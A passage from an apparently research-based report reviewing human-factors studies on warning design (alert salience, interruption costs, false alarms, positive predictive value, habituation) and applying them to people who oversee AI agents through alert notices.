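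Roy Patterson's 1982 guidelines for aircraft warnings recommend setting a warning 15 to 25 decibels above the level at which a person can just hear it in the surrounding noise. If a fan and background music make an alert inaudible below 40 decibels, it should play at 55 to 65. People may miss a quieter alert, and a louder one becomes unpleasant without being much easier to hear. Peryer, Noyes and colleagues describe how a loud sound with an abrupt start can also startle people and briefly impair their performance. A sound with several frequencies is safer than a pure tone, because noise that covers one frequency may leave the others audible.

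This problem is harder in hospitals, because many devices can sound at once and mask one another. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, originally offered a set of short melodies, each standing for a type of problem, such as problems with the heart, breathing or drug delivery. The melodies were similar in rhythm and sound, and they did not suggest their meanings. Sanderson, Wee and Lacherez (2006) found that people had trouble learning them and confused some even after practice.

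Judy Edworthy and colleagues then tested alternatives, including auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for. A heartbeat stood for a heart problem and a rattle of pills for a problem with drug delivery. People recognised and located these more accurately than the melodies. The icons also differ more from one another and contain a wider range of frequencies, which should make them harder to mask. A 2020 amendment to the standard added auditory icons, together with a short abstract sound that indicates how urgent the problem is.

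An AI interface could use the sound of a paper shredder for the analyst's deletion notice, preceded by a faster pulse when the deadline is short. Other problems, such as a wrong figure in a summary or an agent misunderstanding its instructions, have no natural sound, so the designer would have to use speech or a code that the overseer has learned.

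## How a strong alert disrupts the work around it

An alert strong enough to get a busy analyst's attention can also disrupt their work. It may interrupt them mid-sentence, distract them while they read the notice, or leave them unsure where they were when they return to the report. Researchers have studied each of these effects, mostly in separate experiments.

### Five alerts on a radar display

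The radar experiment by Imbert and colleagues shows the trade-off well because it measured both how reliably participants noticed each alert and how well they kept guiding their aircraft. The 30 air traffic specialists saw each of the five alert designs 240 times in all, always at least 15 degrees from the aircraft they were guiding.

Air traffic control already used two of the designs. Lower-level warnings used a steady orange-red word on the aircraft's label, and high-priority conflict alerts used a blinking word, on for 0.8 seconds and off for 0.2. The third design, a prototype for a new European radar display, kept the coloured word and added four yellow chevrons around the label. The chevrons moved outwards about once a second, so the label seemed to sit in a pulsing box.

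The other two designs changed the part of the screen where participants were already looking. In one, circles started at the guided aircraft and closed in on the aircraft that needed attention. In the other, the rest of the radar picture faded within 0.3 seconds, and the aircraft that needed attention shook for about two and a half seconds. The picture then stayed dark until the participant clicked on that aircraft or 20 seconds passed.

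| Alert | Missed (of 240) | Response | Guidance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady word | 20 | Slow | Higher |
| Blinking word | 21 | Slow | Higher |
| Pulsing box | 0 | Fast | Higher |
| Converging circles | 0 | Fastest | Lower |
| Darkened screen | 0 | Fastest | Lower |

Participants took more than twice as long to respond to the coloured words as to the other designs, a difference of about three seconds. They were also slower to look at the words, so at least part of the delay came from not noticing them sooner.

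Distance does not explain the misses. Half the alerts were within 23 degrees of the guided aircraft, and participants missed 23 of those and 18 of the rest. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a letter 15 degrees from where someone is looking has to be more than eight times the smallest size readable when looked at directly, so participants probably couldn't read the words at either distance without looking straight at them. In the debriefing, they said they noticed the coloured words only when they happened to scan the screen.

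The circles and the darkened screen disrupted the primary task more. Participants entered fewer guidance instructions correctly with the darkened screen than with the steady or blinking coloured word or the box. They also did worse with the circles than with the blinking word or the box, though not reliably worse than with the steady word.

The participants' comments fit these results. They said the darkened screen forced them to drop work that might matter more than the alert, and that returning to that work was slow and difficult. It was the only design they called unusable in air traffic control. They called the box the best compromise, but found it hard to look elsewhere while the chevrons were moving.

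### What the radar experiment can show

Imbert and colleagues recommend the pulsing box, but their experiment can't show which of its features made it work. The chevrons were yellow instead of red, covered a larger area than the word, and moved. Imbert and colleagues think the size of the moving area and its changes in speed mattered most, but they did not vary either one separately.

Comparing the two coloured words comes closest to testing a single feature, because the main difference between them was that one blinked. Blinking made no reliable difference to response times, and participants missed almost the same number of each word. The high-priority alert was therefore no easier to notice than the low-priority warning.

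This result is evidence against small, slow blinks rather than against flashing in general. The blink affected only a few letters and left them lit for 80% of each second, so someone glancing at it for 0.3 seconds would see no change half the time, as calculated earlier. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, where flashing prevented almost all misses on a radar display, the whole symbol flashed four times a second.

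Participants were told to put alerts first, which makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. An entry took about three seconds, and participants had about nine seconds on average to make it, but less on some parts of the route. An alert they noticed immediately was more likely to interrupt an entry than a word they found while scanning the screen between entries. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from switching at once, as instructed, rather than from the circles or the darkness. Participants noticed the box quickly without losing accuracy, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they also answered it later than the circles or the darkened screen.

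Imbert and colleagues also say that the box required no extra mental effort. Their data support only the weaker claim that it did no more harm than the coloured words, because they compared the five designs only with one another and did not report how accurately participants guided the aircraft with no alert on the screen. Participants missed none of 240 alerts, but that does not prove that the true miss rate is zero.

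The more disruptive designs may still have uses. Some French controllers can shift their radar picture towards a neighbouring area, which leaves part of their own sector off the screen. They would not see a pulsing box around an aircraft in that part, but circles could still lead their eyes in the right direction. Similarly, if the analyst has minimised the agent's window, a signal that starts beside the text they are writing could direct them to the window. Imbert and colleagues would reserve the darkened screen for absolute emergencies, and doubt that a ground controller should have it even then, since aircraft carry their own collision-avoidance system.

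### A bright frame after the eyes arrive

A strong visual alert can also make its own message harder to deal with. In the first of the four eye-tracking experiments by Einhäuser and colleagues, a brighter frame drew people's eyes sooner but slowed their answers once they were looking. Louder tones did not slow their answers.

But the tone lasted only 0.2 seconds, while the frame stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The frame might have interfered simply because it was still there while the participant examined the square. Einhäuser and colleagues tested this in two more experiments, one with frames and one with tones. In both, the signals lasted between 25 and 800 milliseconds.

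The 19 participants who saw frames looked at the square sooner when the frame lasted at least 200 milliseconds than when it lasted 100 or less, but they took longer to answer after looking when the frame stayed longer. Their total response time was shortest at 200 milliseconds and then rose as the frame lasted longer, up to 600. The 20 participants who heard tones did equally well whatever the tone's length, so only long-lasting frames interfered with judging the square.

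The experiment with frames also compared a faint frame with a fairly bright one. The difference in contrast had no measurable effect on the time between looking and answering. Without further evidence, this result would have cast doubt on the disruption from contrast found in the first experiment.

The fourth experiment changed the frame's contrast during the eye movement. Twenty people took part, with the alert 10 degrees to one side. When their eyes had moved 2 degrees towards it, the computer either left the frame as it was or switched it from bright to faint or from faint to bright. The switch took less than 11 milliseconds and finished before the eyes landed.

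A bright frame sped up answers before the eye movement and slowed them after it. This happened with both loud and quiet tones, although the slowing with quiet tones fell just short of statistical significance. The best frame was therefore bright until the eyes began to move and faint after that.

Einhäuser and colleagues suggest three reasons for the slowing, which may all be partly right. Attention may go to the frame first and then need time to move to the square. People also tend to look longer at salient things. And a bright frame can make the area inside it appear darker, which reduces the contrast of a black square. A fainter frame should reduce the slowing under all three explanations, so the fourth experiment can't distinguish between them.

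The advantage of sound may not hold for every kind of work. Both tasks in these experiments were visual, so a tone didn't compete with what participants were trying to see. If an analyst is on a call, a loud tone could drown out what a colleague is saying. Urgent sounds also tend to annoy people, and these experiments did not measure annoyance.

### Seconds and milliseconds

Imbert and colleagues found differences of about three seconds between designs, roughly 150 to 300 times the slowdown of 10 to 20 milliseconds that Einhäuser and colleagues found. The results are compatible because the two experiments measured different parts of the response under very different conditions.

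The air traffic specialists were busy with a complicated display and could keep guiding their aircraft without ever noticing an alert. Good and bad designs differed mostly in how long the specialists took to notice the alert, or whether they noticed it at all. In the experiments with squares, alerts were frequent, every frame came with a tone, there was little else on the screen, and participants had to answer the alert before they could continue. People rarely miss a signal under these conditions, so researchers can measure much smaller effects.

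The radar experiment could hardly have detected the smaller effect of 10 to 20 milliseconds, because its eye tracker recorded only 60 positions a second, or one about every 17 milliseconds.

For an analyst with a minute to cancel a deletion, noticing the alert matters far more than avoiding a short delay. A delay of 20 milliseconds uses up 0.03% of the minute and a delay of three seconds uses up 5%, but an analyst who misses the alert loses the whole minute. If a designer has to choose, a bright alert that slightly slows reading is better than a faint one that people might miss.

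A bright frame could delay the analyst more when the message is longer. The participants made one simple judgement about a small square, while the analyst has to read a notice and perhaps check some records. If the frame added 20 milliseconds to each of 50 looks, the total delay would be one second. No one has shown that the delay adds up this way, but dimming the frame once the analyst starts to read is an easy way to avoid it.

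### What an interruption costs after it ends

In the tank game described earlier, an interruption delayed people's next move by about two seconds. People also make more errors when they resume work after an interruption, which can be a more serious problem than the delay, especially when they have to do the steps in order.

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick tested how short an interruption can be and still cause such errors. According to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*, 300 undergraduates repeated a series of steps on a computer and had to remember which step came next. In one step, they pressed a key to show whether a letter was closer to the start or the end of the alphabet. Now and then, the computer interrupted them and made them type letters before they could continue.

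Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step of the main task, doubled the rate at which students did the wrong step next. Interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Students made no more errors than usual within the steps themselves, so the interruptions made them lose their place without making them generally careless. Altmann told Medical Xpress (2013) that the likely cause was having to shift attention between tasks, since the interruptions were so short.

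Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst does the wrong step 2% of the time without interruptions, and that 50 alerts a day each take about four seconds to dismiss. If the error rate triples to 6% after each alert, the alerts cause about two extra errors a day. A two-second delay after each alert adds up to less than two minutes a day. The analyst would hardly notice that delay, but one of the errors might be forgetting to update a total.

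An alert can cause such errors even if it needs no action. If an analyst checks the notice, sees that the deletion is harmless and returns to work within three seconds, the interruption has lasted about as long as the one in which the students typed two letters.

An alert disrupts work more when people have to hold more of that work in memory. In all four experiments by Einhäuser and colleagues, participants were slightly more accurate on the primary task just after an alert than at other times. In the first experiment, they got 97.5% of trials right just after an alert and 95.8% without one. Each square was a separate problem and stayed in view, so participants had no place in a sequence to lose. An analyst may therefore recover more easily from an alert when correcting spelling than when reconciling figures across several documents.

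Interruptions can also harm decisions. The results in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* suggest that people remember only some of the information they gathered before an interruption, and use that part when they resume. The paper notes that interruptions usually disrupt work, though findings are mixed.

Imbert and colleagues cite research suggesting that interruptions do more harm when people have no time to memorize the important parts of their work before switching. This may be why participants found it hard to resume after the darkened screen, which took away the picture they were working from. Imbert and colleagues did not measure how long resuming took, so the only evidence of this difficulty is what participants said. Giving people a few seconds to finish a sentence or jot down the next step could make it easier to resume, if the deadline allows.

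### Matching strength to the message

If strong alerts disrupt work more, designers can save them for messages that justify the disruption. Obermayer and Nugent proposed this guideline in 2000, and Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere tested it in *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption* (2007).

The first step was to find signals that people noticed at clearly different speeds. Twelve people played a memory game with 64 cards, or replaced zeros with ones in a table of numbers, while a small blue circle sat in the bottom right corner of the screen. From time to time the circle changed in one of ten ways, and they pressed the space bar when they noticed. Each signal lasted until they responded or 30 seconds had passed.

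People took 9.3 seconds on average to notice a yellow exclamation mark inside the circle, 3.4 seconds to notice the circle slowly growing and shrinking, and 1.2 seconds to notice a copy of the circle that appeared beside the mouse pointer and followed it. Like the converging circles on the radar display, the copy started close to where people were working, so they didn't have to look away to see it.

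No four signals all differed reliably from one another in detection time, so a designer who wants five levels of urgency may end up with levels that look different but work equally well, as with the steady and blinking words on the radar display.

Eleven participants also ranked the signals by how annoying they were, at a stage when the signals carried no message. The circle that followed the pointer was among the most annoying for 82% of participants, and the exclamation mark was among the least annoying for 55%.

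In the second experiment, 24 other people played the memory game while the system offered them hints. When they noticed a signal, they could click on the circle to see the hint. The best hints showed where five matching pairs were. Moderately useful hints pointed out a possible match, which was correct 40% of the time. Useless ones were remarks such as "Nice weather we're having."

Each participant played three 17-minute sessions. In the matched session, the pointer-following circle signaled the best hints, the slowly growing circle signaled the moderate ones, and the exclamation mark signaled the useless ones. In another, the slowly growing circle signaled all the hints. The remaining session had no hints. The researchers did not tell participants how the signals related to the hints.

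People found the interruptions less annoying and the hints more helpful in the matched session, even though both sessions offered the same mix of hints. Of the 20 people in the analysis, 15 preferred the matched session overall, three preferred the session with a single signal, and two preferred having no hints. Seven of the 20 now said, without being asked, that they liked or loved the pointer-following circle.

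Matching did not measurably improve performance. People found about the same number of pairs in all three sessions, and their workload ratings did not differ reliably. Practice and tiredness affected the scores as the sessions went on, and some people played much better than others, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It supports matching only as a way to make alerts more acceptable.

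The effects on annoyance and perceived benefit were also barely statistically significant. Gluck and colleagues excluded four people for missing unusually many hints. That makes sense in a study of how people feel about hints they have seen, but it leaves out the people for whom the signals worked worst.

Some of the improvement may have come from people ignoring the useless hints. Eight of the 20 people worked out all three relationships between signal and hint, and eight used what they had learned to skip useless hints. Others did not work out the pattern or did not trust it. Three kept opening hints announced by the exclamation mark despite noticing that these were usually useless. Gluck and colleagues recommend telling users what each signal means, though they expect some to remain distrustful.

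Matching is harder when people supervise AI agents. In the game, the system knew exactly how useful each hint was, and a good hint helped with the task the person was already doing. The deletion notice doesn't help with the analyst's report, so the analyst may resent a strong signal even when the warning is important. The software must also estimate how serious the deletion is. If it wrongly treats the deletion as routine and uses a signal like the exclamation mark, the analyst might take nine seconds to notice it, nearly all of the ten seconds they can spare. Gluck and colleagues warn against relying on matching when the usefulness ratings are unreliable.

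A designer can reduce this risk by basing the signal's strength on facts the software can check, such as how soon an action becomes permanent and how many records it affects. The agent's assessment of whether the deletion is correct would be a poor basis, because the analyst is there to catch the cases where that assessment is wrong.

### Strong until noticed, quiet afterwards

Any strong alert should become less prominent once the person has noticed it, just as a flashing one should stop flashing. The fourth experiment with frames supports this directly, though the task was simple and the gain was only milliseconds. The radar experiment suggests a larger benefit, since the darkened screen made everything else hard to see until participants clicked on the aircraft.

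The interface needs a way to detect when the person has noticed the alert. The simplest is a timer, and in the experiments with frames, a duration of 200 milliseconds worked best. But those participants looked almost at once. An analyst absorbed in a report may take several seconds to look, and could easily miss a signal that had already ended.

An eye tracker could dim the alert as soon as the analyst looked towards it. But people can look at something without taking it in, as pilots do with mode labels, so a glance shouldn't silence an important alert completely. A click is better evidence that the analyst has noticed, although it takes more effort. The system could dim the alert after a look and stop its movement and sound after a click.

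Imbert and colleagues advise keeping any movement close to the label of the aircraft concerned instead of letting it take over the whole screen. For the deletion notice, a small moving bar beside the text would keep the notice easy to read and the rest of the report visible.

Quieting the alert also helps an analyst who has seen it but wants to finish a sentence first. Imbert and colleagues point out that if someone has good reason to delay responding to an alert, a signal that continues can distract them from more important work.

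The quiet period must end early enough to leave the analyst time to judge the deletion before the deadline. If that takes 50 of the 60 seconds, they can put off opening the notice for only a few seconds, and the bar should start moving again if they haven't opened it by then. If they have an hour to decide, the alert could stay quiet for most of that time. None of these experiments tested an alert that becomes strong again after someone has acknowledged it, so a designer would need to check whether people come to rely on the second signal and dismiss the first without reading it.

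## False alarms and the decision to respond

An analyst who has seen the deletion notice still has to decide whether to interrupt work on the report to respond. That decision depends partly on how often earlier notices turned out to be true. When harmful events are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, and people may start to ignore the true ones too. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It differs from habituation, in which people respond less to a repeated signal even if it is always true.

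### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on three rates. The hit rate (*h*) is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, the false-alarm rate (*f*) is the share of harmless actions it flags, and the base rate (*b*) is the share of all actions that are harmful.

If agents take *N* actions, *N* × *b* of them are harmful, and the detector flags *N* × *b* × *h* of those. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) actions are harmless, and it flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of them. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels *N*:

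PPV = (*h* × *b*) ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, five of which are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it raises 4.75 true alerts (95% of 5) and 99.95 false ones (1% of 9,995). Fewer than 5% of the roughly 105 alerts are true. An overseer who needs 50 seconds to judge each one would spend almost an hour and a half a day on them, nearly all of it on harmless actions.

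The same detector does much better when harmful actions are more common:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | True alerts | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 99.95 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |

If a developer tested the alert system on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 99% of its alerts would be true. The developer could not tell from that test how many of the alerts overseers receive in actual use would be false.

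Catching every harmful action would raise the PPV only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half the alerts to be true, false alarms and true alerts must be equal in number, so the false-alarm rate *f* must equal *h* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*). Here that is 0.95 × 5 ÷ 9,995, or about 0.05%, roughly a twentieth of the original rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

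The detector is far more reliable when it leaves an action unflagged than when it raises an alert. Of the roughly 9,895 actions it leaves unflagged each day, an average of 0.25 are harmful, so it still misses one harmful action every four days.

### How the threshold trades misses against false alarms

Many detectors give each action a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Some harmless actions look suspicious enough to score higher than some harmful ones, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful actions also causes more false alarms. Reducing both missed harmful actions and false alarms at once requires a better detector.

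Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, gives an estimate of the trade-off. The next table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless actions form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to match the detector in the example. The last two columns show the total daily harm from errors, measured in false alarms, if one missed harmful action is as bad as 100 or 1,000 false alarms.

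| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per day | PPV | Harmful actions missed per day | Cost (miss = 100) | Cost (miss = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 505 | 1% | 0.05 | 505 | 550 |
| 95% | 1% | 105 | 4.5% | 0.25 | 125 | 350 |
| 81% | 0.1% | 14 | 29% | 0.95 | 105 | 955 |
| 72% | 0.036% | 7 | 50% | 1.4 | 140 | 1,390 |

Raising the threshold until half the alerts are true would cut the alerts to about seven a day, but the detector would then miss more than a quarter of the harmful actions. Among these four settings, the third is best if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the second is best if a miss is as bad as 1,000.

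The same reasoning gives a rule for a single action. If the chance that it is harmful is *p*, silence costs *p* × (cost of a miss) on average, and an alert costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The alert is worth raising when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any action with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A well-chosen threshold can therefore produce mostly false alarms.

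But this calculation assumes that the overseer deals properly with every alert. At 50 seconds each, the 505 alerts in the first row would take seven hours. The result also changes if people start to ignore alerts, because a true alert can't prevent harm if nobody answers it.

### How people respond to unreliable alerts

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding primary task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none.

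Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, but one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Matching would also undo much of the benefit of a sensitive detector. In the worked example, an overseer who answered a random 4.5% of the 105 alerts would catch one harmful action about every five days. With the strictest threshold in the table, the overseer would answer half the alerts and catch nearly two a day, even though the detector flags fewer harmful actions.

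Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of PPVs. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and they decided whether to rework each container. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

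By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. At the lower rates of true alarms, the average responses looked like probability matching, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

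Ignoring the alarms made sense under the experiment's scoring, which deducted two points either for reworking a good container or for passing a faulty one. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic. For an overseer whose agents might destroy customer records, missing a real problem would do much more harm than responding to a false alarm, but the overseer may still feel the same pressure to get other work done.

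People may also respond late rather than not at all. Manzey and colleagues report that in a study by Getty and colleagues, most people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true but slowly when only 25% were. The worked example's PPV of 4.5% is lower than any tested in these three studies.

### Compliance and reliance

A detector can lose an overseer's trust through false alarms or misses. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, the extent to which people do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the extent to which they leave the monitored process alone while there is no alert. He proposed that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

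Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target on course while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help, and another had a spoken alert that was always right.

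The other two groups had alerts that were right in only 60% of the 80 trials. One group's alert caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other group's alert raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alert | Response time after a true alert | Response time to all failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 0.41 s | 0.42 s |
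| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alert responded much more slowly than those with no alert. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so they seem to have checked the gauge before answering. They also agreed with 35% of the false ones. Students with the miss-prone alert answered at once when it sounded, and were about as fast overall as those with no alert.

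False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students followed the target before any alert or failure in a trial. Average tracking error was 243 with many false alarms and 182 with many misses, compared with about 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The alert with many false alarms never missed a failure, so students who relied on its silence would have tracked as well as those whose alert was always right.

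Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may damage trust in the whole system, or that frequent sounds may disrupt tracking. Each group had only seven or eight students, and the difference in tracking between the two unreliable alerts could have been due to chance. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots also complied less as false alerts became more common, but they did better on a flight-like tracking task. People who ignore alerts have more time for other work than people who check them all.

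Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. Their students left unflagged containers alone however many alarms were false, as long as the system rarely missed a fault. When students could check containers themselves, they checked almost none of the unflagged ones if the system had missed faults in 2% of them, but about 40% if it had missed faults in 7%.

Misses may do more harm in AI supervision than in these experiments. The students with the miss-prone alert could watch the gauge themselves, and they caught about 95% of the failures the alert missed. Nobody can watch 10,000 agent actions a day like that. An overseer may not learn that the detector missed something until a customer complains, so they could keep relying on it heavily when they should have started to rely on it less.

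### Real alerts in air traffic control

Laboratory participants have little at stake, so they may ignore alarms that professionals would answer. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five air traffic control facilities for a cry-wolf effect. Of these alerts, 47% were false. At facilities with higher rates of false alerts, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them later, and aircraft did not come too close together more often. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

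This is good evidence that experienced people can face many false alarms without neglecting true ones, but it does not show that false alarms are harmless in general. More than half of these alerts were true, and many people in the laboratory also responded well when the share was that high. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the facilities may have differed in other ways. Controllers who act before an alert are responding to the aircraft on their screens, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat an alert that was their only source of information.

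The journal article *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) notes that some accounts of aircraft collisions partly blame the cry-wolf effect.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at facilities handling aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based this on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but also that many alerts were very brief. A controller may have seen a brief alert and correctly judged that it needed no action, so a lack of response doesn't necessarily indicate distrust.

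### When false alarms do little harm

Controllers can check a conflict alert against the radar picture. Manzey and colleagues tested the value of this kind of evidence in their second experiment. Before deciding, the 80 students could open a picture of a container's contents. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking took time from their other work. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

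In a third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and students checked only slightly less often. Increasing the workload with a third task, in the fourth experiment, made more difference. When only 10% of alarms were true, students again ignored most of them, although they could still check. When 30% were true, checking remained the most common response.

False alarms therefore seem to do the least harm when people can quickly see why an alert appeared and have time to look. The deletion notice could show, side by side, two of the records that the agent classed as duplicates, so the analyst could see within seconds whether they belonged to the same customer. A notice that said only "high-risk action" would leave the analyst to search the database or guess. None of the studies described here tested this on people supervising AI agents, and many agent errors would take far longer than 14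 seconds to check.

### Alerts that show how likely the danger is

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed that an alert also show how likely the danger is. They tested colour and synthetic-speech versions while people did a tracking task, and concluded that such alerts could help people divide their attention between tasks. But Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that the study had only four participants and that the advantage appeared only when the workload was high.

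Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people and the same simulated plant. The alarm system flagged 68 of every 100 containers. In one version, all 68 alerts were red alarms. In the other, 16 were red alarms, of which 14 were true, and 52 were amber warnings that a container was "possibly" faulty.

Participants who could not check the containers answered 67% of the alerts in the first version. In the second version, which had two alert levels, they answered 99% of the red alarms but 31% of the amber warnings. They also made fewer wrong decisions and completed more supply orders than in the first version.

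The experiment's settings imply that about 15 of the amber warnings were also true. Participants could not tell these from the false ones, so the response rates allow an estimate of where the improvement came from:

| Version | True alerts answered (of 29) | False alerts answered (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 19 | 26 |
| Two levels | 19 | 13 |

By this estimate, the second level halved the unnecessary responses but did not help people catch more faults. People answered more of the true alerts marked red but fewer of those marked amber. Wiczorek and Manzey say the two levels reduce both kinds of error, and cite an earlier experiment by Bustamante and Bliss in which people did answer more of the true alerts. The benefit for catching dangers is therefore less certain than the benefit for saving time.

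When participants could check the containers, they made equally few wrong decisions with either version. Those with one alert level checked 92% of the alerts. Those with two levels checked amber warnings just as often but only 37% of the red alarms, and they again completed more orders.

Likelihood levels may also be less effective than raising the threshold. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey gave each of 60 people one of four systems that were equally good at telling faulty containers from good ones. Participants could not check the contents. The researchers counted a miss whenever a faulty container got through, whether the system had failed to flag it or the person had ignored the alert. They ranked the participants from fewest misses to most.

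| System | Share of alerts that were true | Average rank for misses |
|---|---|---|
| One level, low threshold | 43% | 34.7 |
| Two levels | 88% and 29% | 39.9 |
| Three levels | 88%, 50% and 18% | 31.6 |
| One level, high threshold | 69% | 14.0 |

The high-threshold system led to the fewest misses, even though it flagged fewer faults. Based on the settings, it would have failed to flag about eight of every 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the low-threshold system. But participants answered every alert from the high-threshold system, while those with the low-threshold system ignored enough true alerts to cancel out its advantage. Most people with the three-level system ignored the lowest level, and half answered nearly everything at the middle level, so they were treating the system much like one with a single high threshold.

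A designer should therefore choose a threshold based on what the detector and the overseer catch together. The best setting in this experiment may not suit AI agents, because 30% of the containers were faulty and the two kinds of error were penalized equally. In the worked example, where five in 10,000 actions are harmful, a threshold high enough to make even half the alerts true would leave 28% of the harmful actions unflagged.

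A system could instead interrupt the overseer only for the most likely dangers and put the rest in a list to review between tasks. The results for amber warnings suggest that people would neglect the list if they couldn't easily check its entries. The list also wouldn't help with a deletion that becomes permanent after a minute, unless the software delayed the deletion until somebody had reviewed it.

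## Habituation and too many alerts at once

Habituation may lead the analyst to close the hundredth deletion notice of the year without taking it in, even if every notice was worth reading, so a more accurate detector would not prevent this. Alerts can also fail when several arrive together, each with a one-minute limit, and the analyst has time to judge only one.

People use the phrase "alarm fatigue" for both of these problems, and also for the distrust that false alarms cause. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, for example, defines it as a lack of response caused by too many alarms, through sensory overload and desensitization, and also lists mistrust among the consequences. But each cause needs a different remedy:

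| Cause | What the analyst does | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Sees the notice, assumes it is false and keeps writing | Fewer false alarms, or evidence that is quick to check |
| Habituation | Closes the notice without taking it in | Fewer repeats, a rest, or a change of appearance |
| Overload | Means to deal with the notice but runs out of time | Fewer alerts at once, longer deadlines, or more people |

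In real cases, it is often hard to tell which cause was responsible. In 2010, a hospital patient died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and no one working on the unit remembered hearing them. Investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, but the staff may have grown used to the sound, been too busy to respond, or not heard it.

Any of these causes can lead someone to switch the alerts off. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, describes how a measurement that hovers around its threshold sets off an alarm repeatedly, until the operator's first thought is that the alarm is false. He cites Sorkin's 1989 account of people regularly disabling warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. Disabling a system silences its true alarms as well as its false ones.

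### How quickly people stop looking at a warning

According to a common theory of habituation, people form a mental model of a signal when they first encounter it. If the next signal matches the model, they respond less. If it looks different, or the model has faded after a break from the signal, their response recovers.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University tested habituation to computer security warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* reports that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. People habituated much less to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

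In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked habituation over a working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each and rated how serious each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared in four versions, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also added new pictures of ordinary software each day to help separate habituation from tiredness.

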